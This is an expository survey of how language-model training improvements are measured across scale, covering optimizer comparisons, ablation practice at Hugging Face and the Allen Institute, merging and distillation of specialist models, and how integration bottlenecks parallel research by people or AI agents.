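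The total of 3,360 is very uncertain. When Gundlach and colleagues changed the gap between the LSTM and transformer exponents by 25% in either direction, while keeping the loss at 10¹⁶ operations fixed, the total ranged from 485 to 35,860. When they changed the gap without fixing the loss at a measured point, it ranged from 17 to 2.16 million. The first range is more informative because the second test also changes the losses at scales they had measured. The two scale-dependent changes made up most of the gain in every variation.

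The LSTM's exponent is uncertain. Few researchers have studied how to scale LSTMs, and Gundlach and colleagues concede that better settings might narrow the gap or change its slope. If the settings suit a small LSTM but get steadily worse for larger ones, poor tuning will make the architecture seem to scale badly. The same problem is central to a dispute about optimizers.

### Why claimed optimizer gains shrink

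Researchers often claim that their new optimizers train language models 1.4 to 2 times faster than AdamW. Wen, Hall and colleagues (2025), in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them*, suspected that many of these claims relied on a weak baseline. Several earlier papers had taken AdamW's learning rate from the recipe for GPT-3, OpenAI's 2020 model. Tuning that one setting on a 100-million-parameter model made AdamW up to twice as fast.

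They then compared AdamW with ten other optimizers, tuning each one separately. They varied one setting at a time, kept the new value if it lowered loss by more than 0.003, and repeated this until no change met that threshold. The best settings differed widely between optimizers. Lion worked best with a weight decay of about 0.6 and AdamW with about 0.1, so a comparison that gives both the same value favours one of them.

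After this tuning, no optimizer was more than about 1.4 times as fast as AdamW, measured by the number of tokens needed to reach the same loss. The advantage also shrank with model size. Muon was about 1.3 to 1.4 times as fast on the smallest models, with 130 million parameters, but only about 1.1 times as fast at 1.2 billion. The larger model averaged 67.0% on benchmarks with Muon and 67.2% with AdamW. A curve fitted to 16 runs implied that Muon would be slightly worse than AdamW at 7 billion parameters.

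The best optimizer also depended on the amount of training data. Muon was best at the usual 20 tokens per parameter, but Soap and Kron overtook it at eight times that ratio. Two teams that tested at different ratios could disagree about the best optimizer without either having made a mistake.

The evidence that Muon's gain shrinks with size is weaker than the case for better baselines. Wen and colleagues didn't have enough compute to tune every optimizer fully at 1.2 billion parameters, so they fitted curves to the best settings on smaller models and extrapolated. They checked the extrapolation with a full search only for AdamW, where the predicted settings gave a loss within 0.003 of the best. They also let AdamW's weight decay vary with scale but kept Muon's constant, because one value had been nearly optimal in all their smaller tests. AdamW may therefore have been better tuned than Muon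 at 1.2 billion parameters, where Muon's advantage almost disappeared.

### Replies about weight decay

Qiu, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Hyperparameter Transfer Enables Consistent Gains of Matrix-Preconditioned Optimizers Across Scales*, tested this possibility on models of nearly the same sizes. They tuned each optimizer on a model with 190 million parameters, then set the learning rate and weight decay for larger models by rules based on model width. With these rules, Muon kept a compute-equivalent gain of about 1.4 on models with up to 1.4 billion parameters. With constant settings, the gain quickly vanished as the models grew. When they gave Muon a scaling rule that works well for AdamW, its gain at the largest size fell below 1.1.

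They checked the larger models' settings by doubling and halving them, which never improved the loss. This makes poor tuning a plausible explanation for the shrinking gain, though the two experiments also differed in other ways. Qiu and colleagues used smaller batches and about 20 tokens per parameter, while Wen and colleagues used up to 160.

Wen, Dang and colleagues later supported a similar explanation in *Fantastic Pretraining Optimizers and Where to Find Them II* (2026). Many layers of a transformer rescale their signals, so multiplying all of a layer's parameters by the same number barely affects the model. The layer's effect depends mainly on the direction of its parameters, treated as a single vector. An update of a given size changes the direction of a long vector less than that of a short one. Weight decay keeps the vector short, and so indirectly controls how fast the model learns.

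Their method, Hyperball, controls this directly by fixing the length of both the parameters and the update. At 1.2 billion parameters, ordinary Muon was again about 10% faster than AdamW, but Muon with Hyperball was 20–30% faster. At 8 billion parameters, Muon with Hyperball finished with a loss 0.04 lower than AdamW's, but this comparison is less rigorous because they chose the settings for both runs by hand.

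The benefit of a change like Hyperball could also fail to show up on a small benchmark. On the speedrun track that counts training steps, tuned Muon and Muon with Hyperball both reached the target in 3,325 steps, and the loss with Hyperball was only 0.0008 lower. A contributor judging by step count would have rejected Hyperball.

New methods for setting weight decay can also be compared against weak baselines. *Tune the Baseline First* (2026) examined the reported advantage of one such method, scaled weight decay for Muon. On small models, about 90% of the gain disappeared once constant weight decay was tuned just as carefully. The share that remained grew from about 10% to 21% as the number of active parameters increased eightfold.

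### Muon from the speedrun to a trillion parameters

Muon first appeared in the speedrun's third record, and METR notes that developers later used it for the large models GLM-4.5 and Kimi K2, but it needed changes to work at those sizes. *Muon is Scalable for LLM Training* (Liu, Su and colleagues, 2025) describes the first changes, made at the Chinese company Moonshot AI. Muon's gains had diminished as the company trained larger models on more text, because some parameters kept growing. The original version had no weight decay, so the company added it. On an 800-million-parameter model trained on 100 billion tokens, this gave a lower final loss than either AdamW or the original Muon.

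They also corrected the size of the updates. For a matrix with A rows and B columns, Muon changes each parameter by about 1/√max(A, B) times the learning rate. This factor is 1/32 when the longer side is 1,024 and 1/128 when it is 16,384, so a larger model would get smaller updates at the same learning rate. Multiplying each update by 0.2 × √max(A, B) makes the typical change 0.2 times the learning rate for every matrix, close to AdamW's. With both corrections, Liu and colleagues estimated that Muon needed 52% of AdamW's computation. The later comparisons found smaller gains, so this figure may partly reflect a weaker baseline.

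*Kimi K2* (2025) describes another problem, which appeared when Moonshot trained a model with 53 billion parameters, 9 billion of them active. The largest attention scores rose above 1,000, which usually makes training unstable. Moonshot saw this more often with Muon than with AdamW. It could not use QK-Norm, because the model's compressed form of attention never computes the full key vectors during inference. Capping the scores was not enough either, because the values before the cap could keep growing.

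When the largest score in an attention unit exceeds 100, Moonshot's solution, QK-Clip, shrinks the query and key parameters that produce that unit's scores. For a score of 400, it multiplies both sets of parameters by 0.5, which brings the score back to 100. It leaves other units unchanged. Moonshot then trained Kimi K2, which has just over a trillion parameters, on 15.5 trillion tokens without a spike in loss. The scores reached the limit early and settled below it after about 30% of the run.

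*Motif 3* (2026) reports using QK-Clip for the same reason. *NCP-ArchPreview Technical Report* (2026) traces growing attention scores to an interaction between Muon and a form of QK-Norm that rescales all the attention units in a layer together. This limits the units' total size but allows a few of them to dominate. Rescaling each unit separately fixed the problem. So training with Muon and QK-Norm can be stable or unstable depending on how the rescaling is done, which a summary of the recipe might omit.

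Later evidence doesn't support the prediction that Muon would fall behind AdamW on larger models. *SOAP, Muon, and Beyond* (2026) compared them on two model designs, one with 30 billion parameters (3 billion active) and one with 72 billion (8 billion active). Muon matched or beat AdamW on both, and kept improving with larger batches when AdamW did not. AdamW still worked better for one type of layer. These models differ from the ordinary transformers that Wen and colleagues studied, so the results don't directly test the prediction for 7 billion parameters.

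A method that saves data may not save training time. In small-scale tests, *When Does Muon Actually Win?* (2026) found that Muon won every comparison with equal data, but AdamW was ahead on language when measured by training time. The standard Muon code spent over half of that time on the optimizer's calculations. Wen and colleagues cite work that cuts this overhead to under 10%, so Muon's practical gain depends heavily on how efficient the code is.

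METR suggests that Muon may have carried over to large models because its benefit grows with scale. The controlled comparisons don't clearly show this. As model size increased, Muon's gain over AdamW stayed level in one and shrank in another. A gain can be useful on a large model without growing, if developers can fix what fails as they scale up.

### Predicting a large run from small ones

The most direct way to find out whether a gain depends on model size is to test it at several sizes. One size can't show a trend, and an apparent trend across two may be mostly noise. Researchers also need to compare finished runs. Wen and colleagues found that the loss curves of two optimizers could cross several times as the learning rate fell, so stopping early could reverse the optimizers' ranking.

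Settings have to change with size too. A common method, the maximal update parameterization or muP, aims to make each training step change a layer's output by about the same amount at any width. Suppose one output depends on d inputs. Adam changes each of the d corresponding parameters by roughly the learning rate, and these changes mostly push the output in the same direction, so their total effect is proportional to d times the learning rate. A layer eight times wider therefore needs an eighth of the learning rate. Muon already limits the overall strength of each update, so its learning rate for hidden layers can stay the same if the layers keep their proportions.

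This rule concerns the learning rate. Qiu and colleagues found that weight decay needed its own adjustment, and that making it inversely proportional to width worked well for all the optimizers they tested. They measured weight decay as the fraction removed at each step, which already includes the learning rate. Leaving out either rule reduced Muon's gain.

The theory behind muP describes infinitely wide networks, and real ones can depart from it. When Qiu and colleagues widened a model from 128 to 4,096 units, the best learning rate still drifted for several optimizers. Dividing large matrices into blocks of fixed size, or rescaling each update to a fixed strength, reduced the drift. Qiu and colleagues also advise caution when width grows more than tenfold, because a larger study had found that muP set Adam's learning rate too high. With Hyperball, another approach, the best learning rate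 varied by a factor of about 1.4 in tests across widths and depths, compared with 2 to 4 for the ordinary optimizers.

Experiments need repeated seeds because small errors in loss become large errors in compute-equivalent gain. Qiu and colleagues cite a case in which loss is proportional to computation raised to the power −0.05. At a loss of 3 nats, a gain of 1.4 lowers loss by about 0.050, and a gain of 1.1 lowers it by 0.014. The smaller reduction is about as large as the seed noise in Thomas's setup and four times the noise in Sengupta's. The dispute over whether Muon's advantage is shrinking towards 1.1 or holding at 1.4 therefore concerns a difference in loss of less than 0.04 nats.

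In work on nanochat, Karpathy found that many ideas that work on the 12-layer model, which trains in about five minutes, also work on larger ones. Precise settings transfer less reliably, and Karpathy advises checking them at the target size. A lab can use small models to choose which ideas to keep and a few larger runs to choose their settings.

### What small tests still miss

A smooth curve fitted to small models can't predict a failure that begins only above a certain size. Examples include HybridNorm's failure at 3 billion parameters and the problem with attention scores in Moonshot's 53-billion-parameter model. Recording internal quantities helps, since attention scores can rise before the loss jumps. But the team has to know which quantity to watch, and a new combination of changes may fail in a new way.

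Small tests also eliminate changes that would help only on large models. Gundlach and colleagues raise the possibility that some algorithms make small models worse and large ones better. A team that scales up only the winners of small tests will never find such algorithms. Testing some rejected ideas at a larger size would catch a few of them, but each run uses computation that could have gone to more promising candidates.

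Multiplying separate gains can also give the wrong total when one of them depends on scale. Suppose better code doubles the training that any model gets from the same computation, and a new architecture has a gain of 10 that grows with scale as quickly as the transformer's gain over the LSTM. Multiplying the two predicts a combined gain of 20. But the faster code also lets the new architecture train at a larger effective scale, where its advantage is about 1.3 times larger, so the combined gain is about 26. If the architecture's gain shrank with scale instead, the combined gain would be less than 20, even if neither change interfered with the other.

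Few studies have measured how interactions change with model size. The fits described above compare whole recipes or single changes, but tracking one interaction requires training four recipes at every size, each with several seeds. The attention pair that Zhao and colleagues tested retained more of its predicted gain on the larger model, but the noise is too large to establish a trend. The largest models usually have no comparison run. Moonshot did not train a second trillion-parameter model with AdamW. Kimi K2 therefore shows that the repaired combination works, but not how much of Muon's small-scale gain it retained.

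## How labs merge parallel findings into one training recipe

Few labs can afford to train a second full-size model for comparison, so they must settle most of a large model's recipe beforehand with smaller tests. Some labs accept changes one at a time, while others screen many in parallel and then test the promising ones together. Several companies have begun to train separate specialist models and merge the finished models instead of the recipes.

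### One change at a time

Hugging Face's *The Smol Training Playbook* (2025) describes how the company developed SmolLM3, a language model with 3 billion parameters. The playbook's central rule is never to change anything without a test showing that the change helps. A change passes if it improves the skills the team cares about, or if it has a practical benefit, such as lower memory use, without reducing performance too much. The rule also covers software updates and two-line code edits.

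The company recommends sequential promotion, in these steps:

1. Start from a recipe that has already produced a good model.
2. Change one thing and keep everything else the same, adjusting the model's width or depth if the change would alter its size.
3. Train the changed model and compare its loss and benchmark scores with the baseline's.
4. If the change passes, make the result the new baseline and test the next change against it.

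The main test setup was a 1-billion-parameter model trained on 45 billion tokens. Each test took about a day and a half on eight H100 processors, or about 290 processor-hours. A single test uses little compute, but twenty in a row would take 30 days, as long as SmolLM3's main training run. A team with more processors can test several changes against the same baseline at once, but if two pass, it still has to test them together.

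Hugging Face used 115,200 processor-hours to run more than 100 ablations for SmolLM3. Debugging and a restart used another 46,080. Together, they used 58% as many processor-hours as the main training run, which took 276,480.

As in the speedrun, this approach can miss two changes that help only as a pair, and the order of the tests can affect which changes the team keeps. The company suggests also removing each change from the combined recipe in turn, if the budget allows. This identifies changes that no longer help, but it doesn't identify rejected changes that would now help. The company advises against testing every combination, and it doesn't propose a factorial design like Sengupta's.

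Hugging Face also advises that if a change hurts a small model, teams can confidently rule it out for a large one. This saves computation, but it would eliminate any change that helps only on large models.

### A fault that the small tests missed

SmolLM3's main run went wrong despite these precautions. About 1 trillion tokens into a planned 11 trillion, it scored lower on benchmarks than SmolLM2, an older 1.7-billion-parameter model, had at the same stage. SmolLM3 was larger and had better data, so it should have scored higher. Its loss was still falling and showed no sign of a problem.

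The cause was a random seed. SmolLM3 didn't fit in one processor's memory, so the software used tensor parallelism to split each layer between two processors. Both processors used the same seed to choose starting values, so the two halves began with correlated parameters, and the model learned less well. The engineers confirmed this by training a 1.7-billion-parameter model with SmolLM3's recipe, once with the split and once without. The split version had a higher loss. They fixed the fault by giving each processor a different seed, and restarted the main run from the beginning.

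The 1-billion-parameter tests could not have revealed this fault, because those models fitted on one processor. The team's ablations at the full 3 billion parameters did split the model across processors, but the results seemed sensible. The baseline and the changed recipe both had the fault, so the difference between them could stay almost the same. The team noticed the problem only because it had SmolLM2's scores from partway through training to compare against.

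The data loader, the software that feeds text to the model, caused another problem. It built an index that grew with the length of the run, which slowed training. The effect barely showed in short tests. Switching to the loader the engineers had used for SmolLM2 stopped the slowdowns but made the loss noisier. The replacement read each document's passages in order, so one long, low-quality file could fill a whole batch. Shuffling the passages in advance solved that.

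Both faults came from differences between SmolLM2 and SmolLM3 that nobody had tested separately, so the company had not fully followed its own rule. But the rule made the seed fault easier to find. The engineers had already tested the changes to the architecture and data, which left few possible causes, and they fixed the fault within a day of noticing the low scores.

### Screening datasets in parallel

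*Olmo 3* (Ettinger, Bertsch and colleagues, 2025) describes a process that lets more people work at once. Olmo 3 is a family of open language models with 7 and 32 billion parameters from the Allen Institute for AI, a nonprofit. After the main training on nearly 6 trillion tokens, the team trained the models on another 100 billion tokens chosen to improve particular skills, a stage called midtraining. Team members worked in parallel to find datasets for math, coding, question answering, instruction following and reasoning.

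To screen a dataset, they mixed 5 billion tokens from it with 5 billion tokens of ordinary web text and continued training an existing model on the mixture while lowering the learning rate. They compared the result with a control trained on 10 billion tokens of web text alone. Without the control, they might have credited the dataset with an improvement that any extra training would have brought.

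For example, one dataset consisted of quiz questions that a language model had written from Reddit discussions. The model trained on it scored 58.8% on MMLU, a broad multiple-choice exam, compared with 55.6% for the control. It scored 21.2% on GSM8K, a set of school math problems, slightly below the control's 22.4%.

Some datasets were too small for this design, so the team used shorter runs or a smaller share of the new data. Other tests had no web-only control. The gains reported for the math datasets are measured against the same model before the extra training, so they include whatever the model would have gained from extra training on web text.

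The team tested 25 sources of math data in 80 runs and kept five. It tested two of the five as a pair, so there are four gains on GSM8K: 38.2, 27.4, 13.9 and 13.0 points. They sum to 92.5 points, but the finished 7-billion-parameter model scored only 75.5%, so the gains could not have added up in full even from a starting score of zero.

A score can't exceed 100%, so each gain leaves less room for the next. Each source also made up about half of the text in its own test but only 1% to 11% of the final mixture, where all the sources shared a fixed number of tokens. Interference may therefore not be the main reason the gains didn't add up. Testing sources separately helps in choosing datasets, but it can't predict the combined score.

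### Five rounds of integration tests

Whenever enough new datasets had passed, the team combined them with the strong sources from the previous mixture to make a new full mixture of 100 billion tokens. It trained a model on this mixture and tested the model's skills, then briefly trained the model to follow instructions and tested it again, because a better base model doesn't always become a better assistant.

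An integration test uses ten times as many tokens as a screening test, so at the speed the team reports for the 7-billion-parameter model, it would take about 3,600 processor-hours instead of 360. If every math test used the full 10 billion tokens, screening math data alone would have taken about 29,000 processor-hours, compared with 18,000 for five integration tests.

There were five major rounds, and Ettinger and colleagues report scores for three of them.

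| Skill | Round 1 | Round 3 | Round 5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Multiple choice, science and technology | 64.3 | 64.9 | 65.3 |
| Multiple choice, other subjects | 75.2 | 75.7 | 76.1 |
| Other question answering | 68.3 | 68.1 | 70.8 |
| Math | 47.4 | 48.7 | 57.1 |
| Code | 23.4 | 24.4 | 27.7 |
| Filling gaps in code | 28.4 | 31.9 | 29.4 |
| Overall average | 49.7 | 50.7 | 53.1 |
| Average after instruction training | 35.2 | 35.3 | 37.3 |

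The overall average rose each time, but performance at filling gaps in code fell between rounds 3 and 5. Some of the smaller changes may be noise. When the team later midtrained the 32-billion-parameter model twice with different seeds, the two runs' math scores differed by 1.3 points, as much as math improved between rounds 1 and 3. The 8.4-point gain in round 5 is much harder to attribute to chance.

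An integration test shows whether a mixture works, but not which sources are responsible. By round 5 the team had also begun removing text that overlapped with benchmark questions. That probably lowered some scores, so the new datasets may have helped more than the table suggests.

To see how skills trade off against each other, the team also trained on two unbalanced mixtures, one without math, code and reasoning data and the other without question-answering and instruction data.

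| Mixture | Multiple choice, science and technology | Multiple choice, other subjects | Other question answering | Math | Code |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Without math, code and reasoning | 66.3 | 78.1 | 72.5 | 27.5 | 11.9 |
| Without question answering and instructions | 62.5 | 69.6 | 65.9 | 60.8 | 35.6 |
| Final mixture | 66.4 | 77.4 | 73.1 | 57.3 | 31.2 |

The final mixture scored 89% of the way from the weaker unbalanced mixture to the stronger one in math and 81% of the way in code, and it nearly matched the better one on question answering. Gaining the last 3.5 points in math would have lowered scores by more than 7 points on two of the question-answering measures. The same mixture scored 27.7 for code in the first table and 31.2 here, probably because the team started from a different pretrained model. Small differences between rounds are meaningful only if the starting model stays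 the same.

Integration tests can also show that a drop in score seen in screening doesn't matter. Tested alone, one set of reasoning data lowered the MMLU score from 55.2% to 53.7%. But when the team added all its reasoning and instruction data to a 100-billion-token mixture, without increasing the total amount of text, every average score rose, including the multiple-choice averages. The larger collection included question-answering examples, which may have compensated for the loss.

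### Adding late data without repeating the search

The team also had to decide how much of each type of text to use in the main training stage. It sorted web pages into 24 topics and searched for the best proportions in three steps:

1. Train many models with 30 million parameters on 3 billion tokens each, giving each model a different mixture.
2. For each benchmark task, fit a formula that predicts the score from the proportions.
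3. Find the mixture with the best predicted average, without repeating any type of text too often.

As a rule of thumb, the first step needs five models for each type of text, so 24 topics would need 120 models. Some data was ready much later than the rest, and repeating the whole search each time new data arrived would have taken a lot of compute. So the team froze the proportions it had already found, treated the old mixture as a single source, and searched only for the best balance between that source and the new ones.

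By the same rule of thumb, adding one new source to the 24 topics would take 125 small models in a full search. Freezing the old mixture leaves only two sources to balance, so the search would take ten. Ettinger and colleagues used this method in three rounds. They started with web topics and the balance between sources, then added programming languages, and finally the topics of academic documents, which were ready last.

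If an old source made up a share q of the frozen mixture and the new data makes up a share λ of the new mixture, the old source's share becomes (1 − λ)q. Every old source's share shrinks by the same factor, so the method assumes that new data doesn't change the best proportions among the old sources.

That assumption can fail when sources overlap. Suppose the frozen mixture is 60% science pages and 40% fiction, and the team adds academic papers as 20% of the new mixture. The method keeps the old 60:40 ratio, so the new mixture has 48% science pages and 32% fiction. If the model learns much the same things from the papers as from the science pages, a mixture with fewer science pages and more fiction might work better, but the method can't find it. A team could check by occasionally repeating the full search, or by testing a few mixtures with different ratios of science pages to fiction.

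The first round also relied on proportions transferring between datasets, because the team chose its web proportions using an older collection while still preparing the new one. In tests on 1-billion-parameter models, the chosen web proportions gave a higher average score than the natural proportions, although 13 of 54 tasks got slightly worse. This result is stronger evidence for the basic search than for the freezing step. Comparing the freezing step with a full new search would test it directly.

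### Averaging specialist models

Even after screening and integration tests, a single training run still has to suit every skill. A lab can avoid some of the conflict between skills by letting each team train its own copy of a model. Cohere's *Command A* (2025) describes this approach for a 111-billion-parameter model for businesses. The company started with one model that could already follow instructions and trained six specialist versions of it, for code, safety, math, multilingual use, answering from supplied documents, and general work with long texts. Each team could choose its own data and settings.

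The company then averaged the specialists' parameters:

merged parameter = w₁θ₁ + w₂θ₂ + … + w₆θ₆

Here θ₁ to θ₆ are the values of the same parameter in the six models, and the weights w₁ to w₆ add up to 1. For two models with values of 0.8 and 1.2, equal weights give a merged value of 1.0. The company trained a second set of specialists from the merged model and averaged those too.

Averaging can work because the specialists started from the same point. *Branch and Consolidate* (2026) notes that merging works well when the models stay in a shared "basin", a region of parameter settings that perform similarly well. Two models trained from different random starting points might divide the same work differently among their parameters, and averaging those parameters could ruin both models.

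Cohere reports that scores fell by only 1.8% on average relative to the specialists, with code scores falling the most. Most scores stayed within 2.5% of the best specialist's, and some rose. A short round of further training at a low learning rate then raised many scores to the specialists' level or above.

A 1.8% drop in score can mean losing much more than 1.8% of the gain. Suppose a specialist raises a score from 60 to 70, and the merged model scores 68.7. It has kept 87% of the gain. If the score had started at 68 instead of 60, the merged model would have kept only 35%.

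The average also hides differences between tasks. The finished model, after all later training, scored 55.7% on translating programs from COBOL to Python, while the code specialist scored 64.6%. But on SWE-bench Verified, a test of fixing real software problems, the finished model scored 26.8% and the specialist 23.4%.

Some specialist models harmed each other when merged, and the company calls these cases collisions. To find them, it merged the models with one specialist left out at a time. Even small differences in the style or formatting of the specialists' shared data could cause a collision. The company therefore included a little data from other areas in each specialist's training, and concluded that consistency between specialists mattered more than maximizing each one's performance.

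Testing an average takes more work than calculating it, because the company tracked about 500 measures and had to run a new evaluation for every candidate set of weights. It chose the weights by hand, giving more to specialists whose skills had suffered and trying small changes to the best candidate. Raising one weight means lowering others, and the resulting losses were hard to predict. Much of the work also went into changing the specialists' training to make them merge well, so the teams were not fully independent.

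### Training one model on the specialists' outputs

For its model DeepSeek-V3.2, DeepSeek (2025) trained specialist models for areas such as math, programming and web search, all from the same pretrained model. It then trained a single model on text generated by all the specialists. This is a form of distillation, which means training one model to imitate another.

DeepSeek says that models trained this way performed "only marginally below" the specialists and that further reinforcement learning effectively closed the gap, but it gives no figure for the gap with this statement. The final comparison also favours the combined model, because it had extra training that might have improved the specialists too. In that extra training, DeepSeek trained reasoning, agent tasks and human preferences together, because a model trained on them in sequence can forget earlier skills.

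More recent models use on-policy distillation, in which the combined model, called the student, writes its own answers and the specialists act as teachers. *DeepSeek-V4* (2026) describes training experts separately and then combining them this way. For each token in the student's answer, the software compares the probabilities that the student and the teacher gave it. The student learns to reduce the average of

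log(student's probability / teacher's probability)

If the student gave a token a probability of 0.5 and the teacher gave it 0.1, the value is log(0.5/0.1), or about 1.61, and training makes the student less likely to choose that token. If they agree, the value is zero. The advantage over copying the specialists' text is that the student gets corrections in the situations its own answers lead to, including after it makes a mistake.

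*Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) uses the method with two specialists, *Motif 3* with seven, and *Solar Open 2 Technical Report* (2026) with twelve. All three send each task to one suitable teacher, so teacher computation doesn't grow with the number of specialists. Memory is a harder problem. Solar Open 2's twelve teachers have 250 billion parameters each, too many to fit on the processors together, so its developers load them one at a time as needed.

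Giving each task one teacher avoids contradictory corrections on that task, but the student still has to learn all the skills with the same parameters. *Branch and Consolidate* warns that distillation can erode the student's existing abilities. It reports that Nvidia guards against this in Nemotron 3 Ultra by using an earlier version of the student as the teacher in areas no specialist covers.

Researchers disagree about whether distillation is worth the extra compute. *Branch and Consolidate* describes the gains from averaging large language models as less reliable, and uses averaging only to create a better starting point for distillation. But *Strong Starts, Simple Recipes* (2026) cites a study in which averaging recovered most of the gains.

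*Training-Free On-Policy Distillation* (2026) merges a math specialist and a code specialist, both based on Olmo 3 7B, without further training. The method records the inputs to each layer as each specialist processes its own answers, then calculates the merged layers from those records. The merged model kept most of each specialist's gains on seven benchmarks and was more accurate on average than either specialist. Beating the specialists on average is a fairly low bar, because the average covers both subjects and each specialist was trained in only one.

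These methods can combine skills but not every kind of improvement. Averaging requires models with the same layout, so it can't merge one team's new architecture with another's. It also can't combine two efficiency gains to make a single pretraining run more efficient, because each team has already trained its own model. Labs still have to test such changes together in one recipe.

### The cost of complexity and who decides

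Every accepted change can also add code that later changes have to work with. Hugging Face counted about 269,000 lines of code in Megatron-LM, the training software used for Kimi K2, and about 9,000 in TorchTitan, a newer alternative with fewer features. Simpler code is often better for quick experiments, but a large run may need features that only the larger system has. Developers may then have to move a change from one codebase to the other, and the audits showed that such transfers can fail.

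Testing a small improvement may take more compute than the improvement saves. A change that shortened SmolLM3's main run by 0.5% would save about 1,400 processor-hours, roughly what five of the 1-billion-parameter tests used. If the engineers needed more tests than that, the change would save compute overall only if they used it again in later models.

Teams therefore reject some options that do no harm. Ettinger and colleagues dropped their optimized web proportions from midtraining because the results were no better than with the natural proportions. Cohere tried more complex ways of merging models and found no significant improvement over a weighted average. Weighted averages also make it easier to trace what went into the model, because a merge of merges is still one weighted average.

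How a lab organizes its work determines who decides what enters the recipe. Hugging Face recommends only a handful of people for pretraining, so the same people can run the tests and make the decisions. For Olmo 3, people tested datasets separately, but the team judged the combined mixtures centrally on a common set of 43 tasks. The team removed tasks that were too noisy and held back four benchmarks until release to check that it hadn't tuned the recipe to the tests used in development. At Cohere, each team controlled its own specialist model, but the merging weights determined how much it influenced the final model.

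Tests can't settle all of these decisions, because some depend on what the model is for. Olmo 3's developers could have had a model that was better at math but worse at answering questions. A team that works only on math and a team that works on general knowledge could agree on every measurement and still have reason to prefer different mixtures.

### What is known about closed labs

These accounts come from organizations that release their models' parameters, and only some of those organizations also release their data and code. The companies with the strongest models publish much less about their methods. For Google, the best public evidence is Dean and Shazeer's description of testing changes at small scale, then scaling them up and stacking them. It gives the order of the steps, but not how many changes go into each bundle, how large the integration tests are or how much gain a change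 must show to be accepted.

Other closed labs probably also screen changes on small models and combine them before a large run, because they face the same costs. They may also merge or distill specialist models, since many open developers do, but that is more speculative. We can't infer from the open accounts how often closed labs' integration tests fail or how much of the separate gains they keep.

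## Whether integration limits research by many people or AI agents at once

Any number of people or AI agents can look for improvements at the same time, but a lab usually wants to combine their findings in one training recipe. Each change it accepts alters the baseline for the next test, so a gain measured last week may no longer hold. If the lab tests and accepts changes one at a time, adding researchers produces more changes to test but doesn't speed up the testing.

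Suppose each researcher finds one promising change every 20 days, and the lab needs two days to test a change against the current recipe. Ten researchers then supply changes as fast as the lab can test them. Twenty researchers supply one a day, but the lab still tests only one every two days, so the queue grows by about 15 changes a month. The extra ten researchers only give the lab a longer list to choose from.

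*Local Work, Global Progress* (Ilin and Richtárik, 2026) works out when a coordinator can safely accept several proposals at once. In its model, each agent controls one part of a shared solution, and two parts are linked if some term in the overall score depends on both. Agents can change unlinked parts at the same time, and their gains add exactly. Changing linked parts at the same time is riskier. For example, if two robots are heading towards each other in the same lane, either can avoid a crash by moving to the other lane, but if both move, they still crash.

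When a single score depends on every part, all the parts are linked, and the coordinator can safely accept only one proposal per round without a further test. Every choice in a training recipe affects the same loss, so the cautious way to improve a recipe is to promote changes one at a time. Ilin and Richtárik also let the coordinator accept linked proposals together if it tests the combination first. In a robot-routing task with six agents, this cut the search time by about 30%. Google's bundles and Olmo 3's integration rounds apply the same idea to model training.

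### Twenty candidates and two-day tests

Suppose a lab has 20 candidate changes and each test takes two days. If the lab tests them one at a time, adding each successful change to the baseline before testing the next, the process takes 40 days, whether the lab employs five researchers or 5,000. With more computers, the lab can save time by running more tests at once.

| Approach | Training runs | Time | What the lab learns |
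|---|---|---|---|
| Sequential promotion | 20 | 40 days | Whether each change helps on top of those already accepted |
| Test all remaining candidates each round and accept the best | 105 if five succeed | 12 days | The same, with a better choice of order |
| Parallel screen | about 40 | 2 days | The average effect of each change |
| Screen for every pair | at least 211 | 2 days | Average effects and all pairwise interactions |
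| Every combination | 1,048,576 | 2 days | All interactions |

The second approach works well when most candidates fail. If five succeed, the lab needs five rounds to accept them and a sixth to find that nothing else helps. If all 20 succeed, it needs 20 rounds and is back to 40 days.

The parallel screen resembles Sengupta's experiment with five changes. Every recipe in the screen has a mirror image, in which the changes that were on are off and those that were off are on. Two changes that are both on in one recipe are both off in its mirror image, so their interaction affects both recipes equally and cancels out when the lab compares them. Each change is on in 20 runs and off in 20, so the estimate of its average effect has a standard error of about a third of the seed noise. Testing changes one at a time with the same precision would take 420 runs, 20 of the baseline and 20 of each candidate.

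Estimating interactions takes much more computation. Twenty changes form 190 pairs, so the lab must estimate 190 interactions, 20 average effects and one overall average, which requires testing at least 211 recipes. Running all 211 at once takes a twentieth of the time of sequential promotion but over ten times as much computation.

In a Hacker News thread about SkyPilot's version of autoresearch, a commenter explained that sequential search uses computation more efficiently than parallel search because it can use each result to choose the next experiment. SkyPilot's software runs jobs on cloud computers. In its version, one agent with 16 graphics processors ran about 910 experiments in eight hours, testing grids of 10 to 13 recipes at a time to catch interactions. According to another commenter, it matched the result of a single processor in an eighth of the time, which makes it half as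 efficient per processor-hour.

When clashes are rare, testing changes in bundles is a faster compromise. Suppose 1.5% of pairs clash, so that about half of all ten-change bundles have no clashes. The lab tests a bundle in two days. If the result is bad, it spends two more days on ten parallel runs, each leaving out a different change. If only one pair clashes, removing either change in that pair fixes the recipe, so two of the ten runs succeed. On average, the lab gets a working recipe with nine or ten of the changes in just under three days, compared with 20 days for sequential promotion. About one bundle in seven has more than one clash and usually needs another round.

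This calculation assumes that a clash causes an obvious failure. But a lab needs repeated runs to find interactions as small as Sengupta's in a bundle, and must then decide which ones are worth fixing.

### What still happens in sequence

A typical recipe in a screen of 20 changes contains about ten of them, so all 20 must work in the same code, in almost any combination, before the screen can start. Much of the integration work therefore comes before the measurements. Even with only five changes, Sengupta had to tune the optimizers and repair the code before the 32 final runs, which could then all have happened at once.

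The results of a screen also create new work. Sengupta's attention gate had almost no effect on average, so the obvious next step is to remove it from the recipe with all five changes. But the recipe with only the other four wasn't among the 16 tested, so testing it would take another round of experiments.

Debugging is even more sequential, because engineers can't plan a repair until they have seen the failure. They can test several explanations in parallel, but one fault may hide another. A lab also has to repeat some checks as it scales up, and adding researchers doesn't make the full-size run finish sooner. The SmolLM3 team, for example, discovered a seed fault only during the main run.

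A lab may also choose to keep integration slow. In the Dwarkesh Podcast interview, Dean said that if AI systems explore algorithmic ideas, people should still decide which changes enter the core codebase. He proposed this as a safeguard against uncontrolled self-improvement. The lab could then accept only as many changes as people can review.

### Agents that do the merging

The main argument against a fixed limit is that much of integration is ordinary labour. Someone has to rewrite a change for the current code, start the tests, read the logs and work out what broke. If AI agents can do this quickly, the two days per change in the queue example might fall to one day, or to an hour plus the training run.

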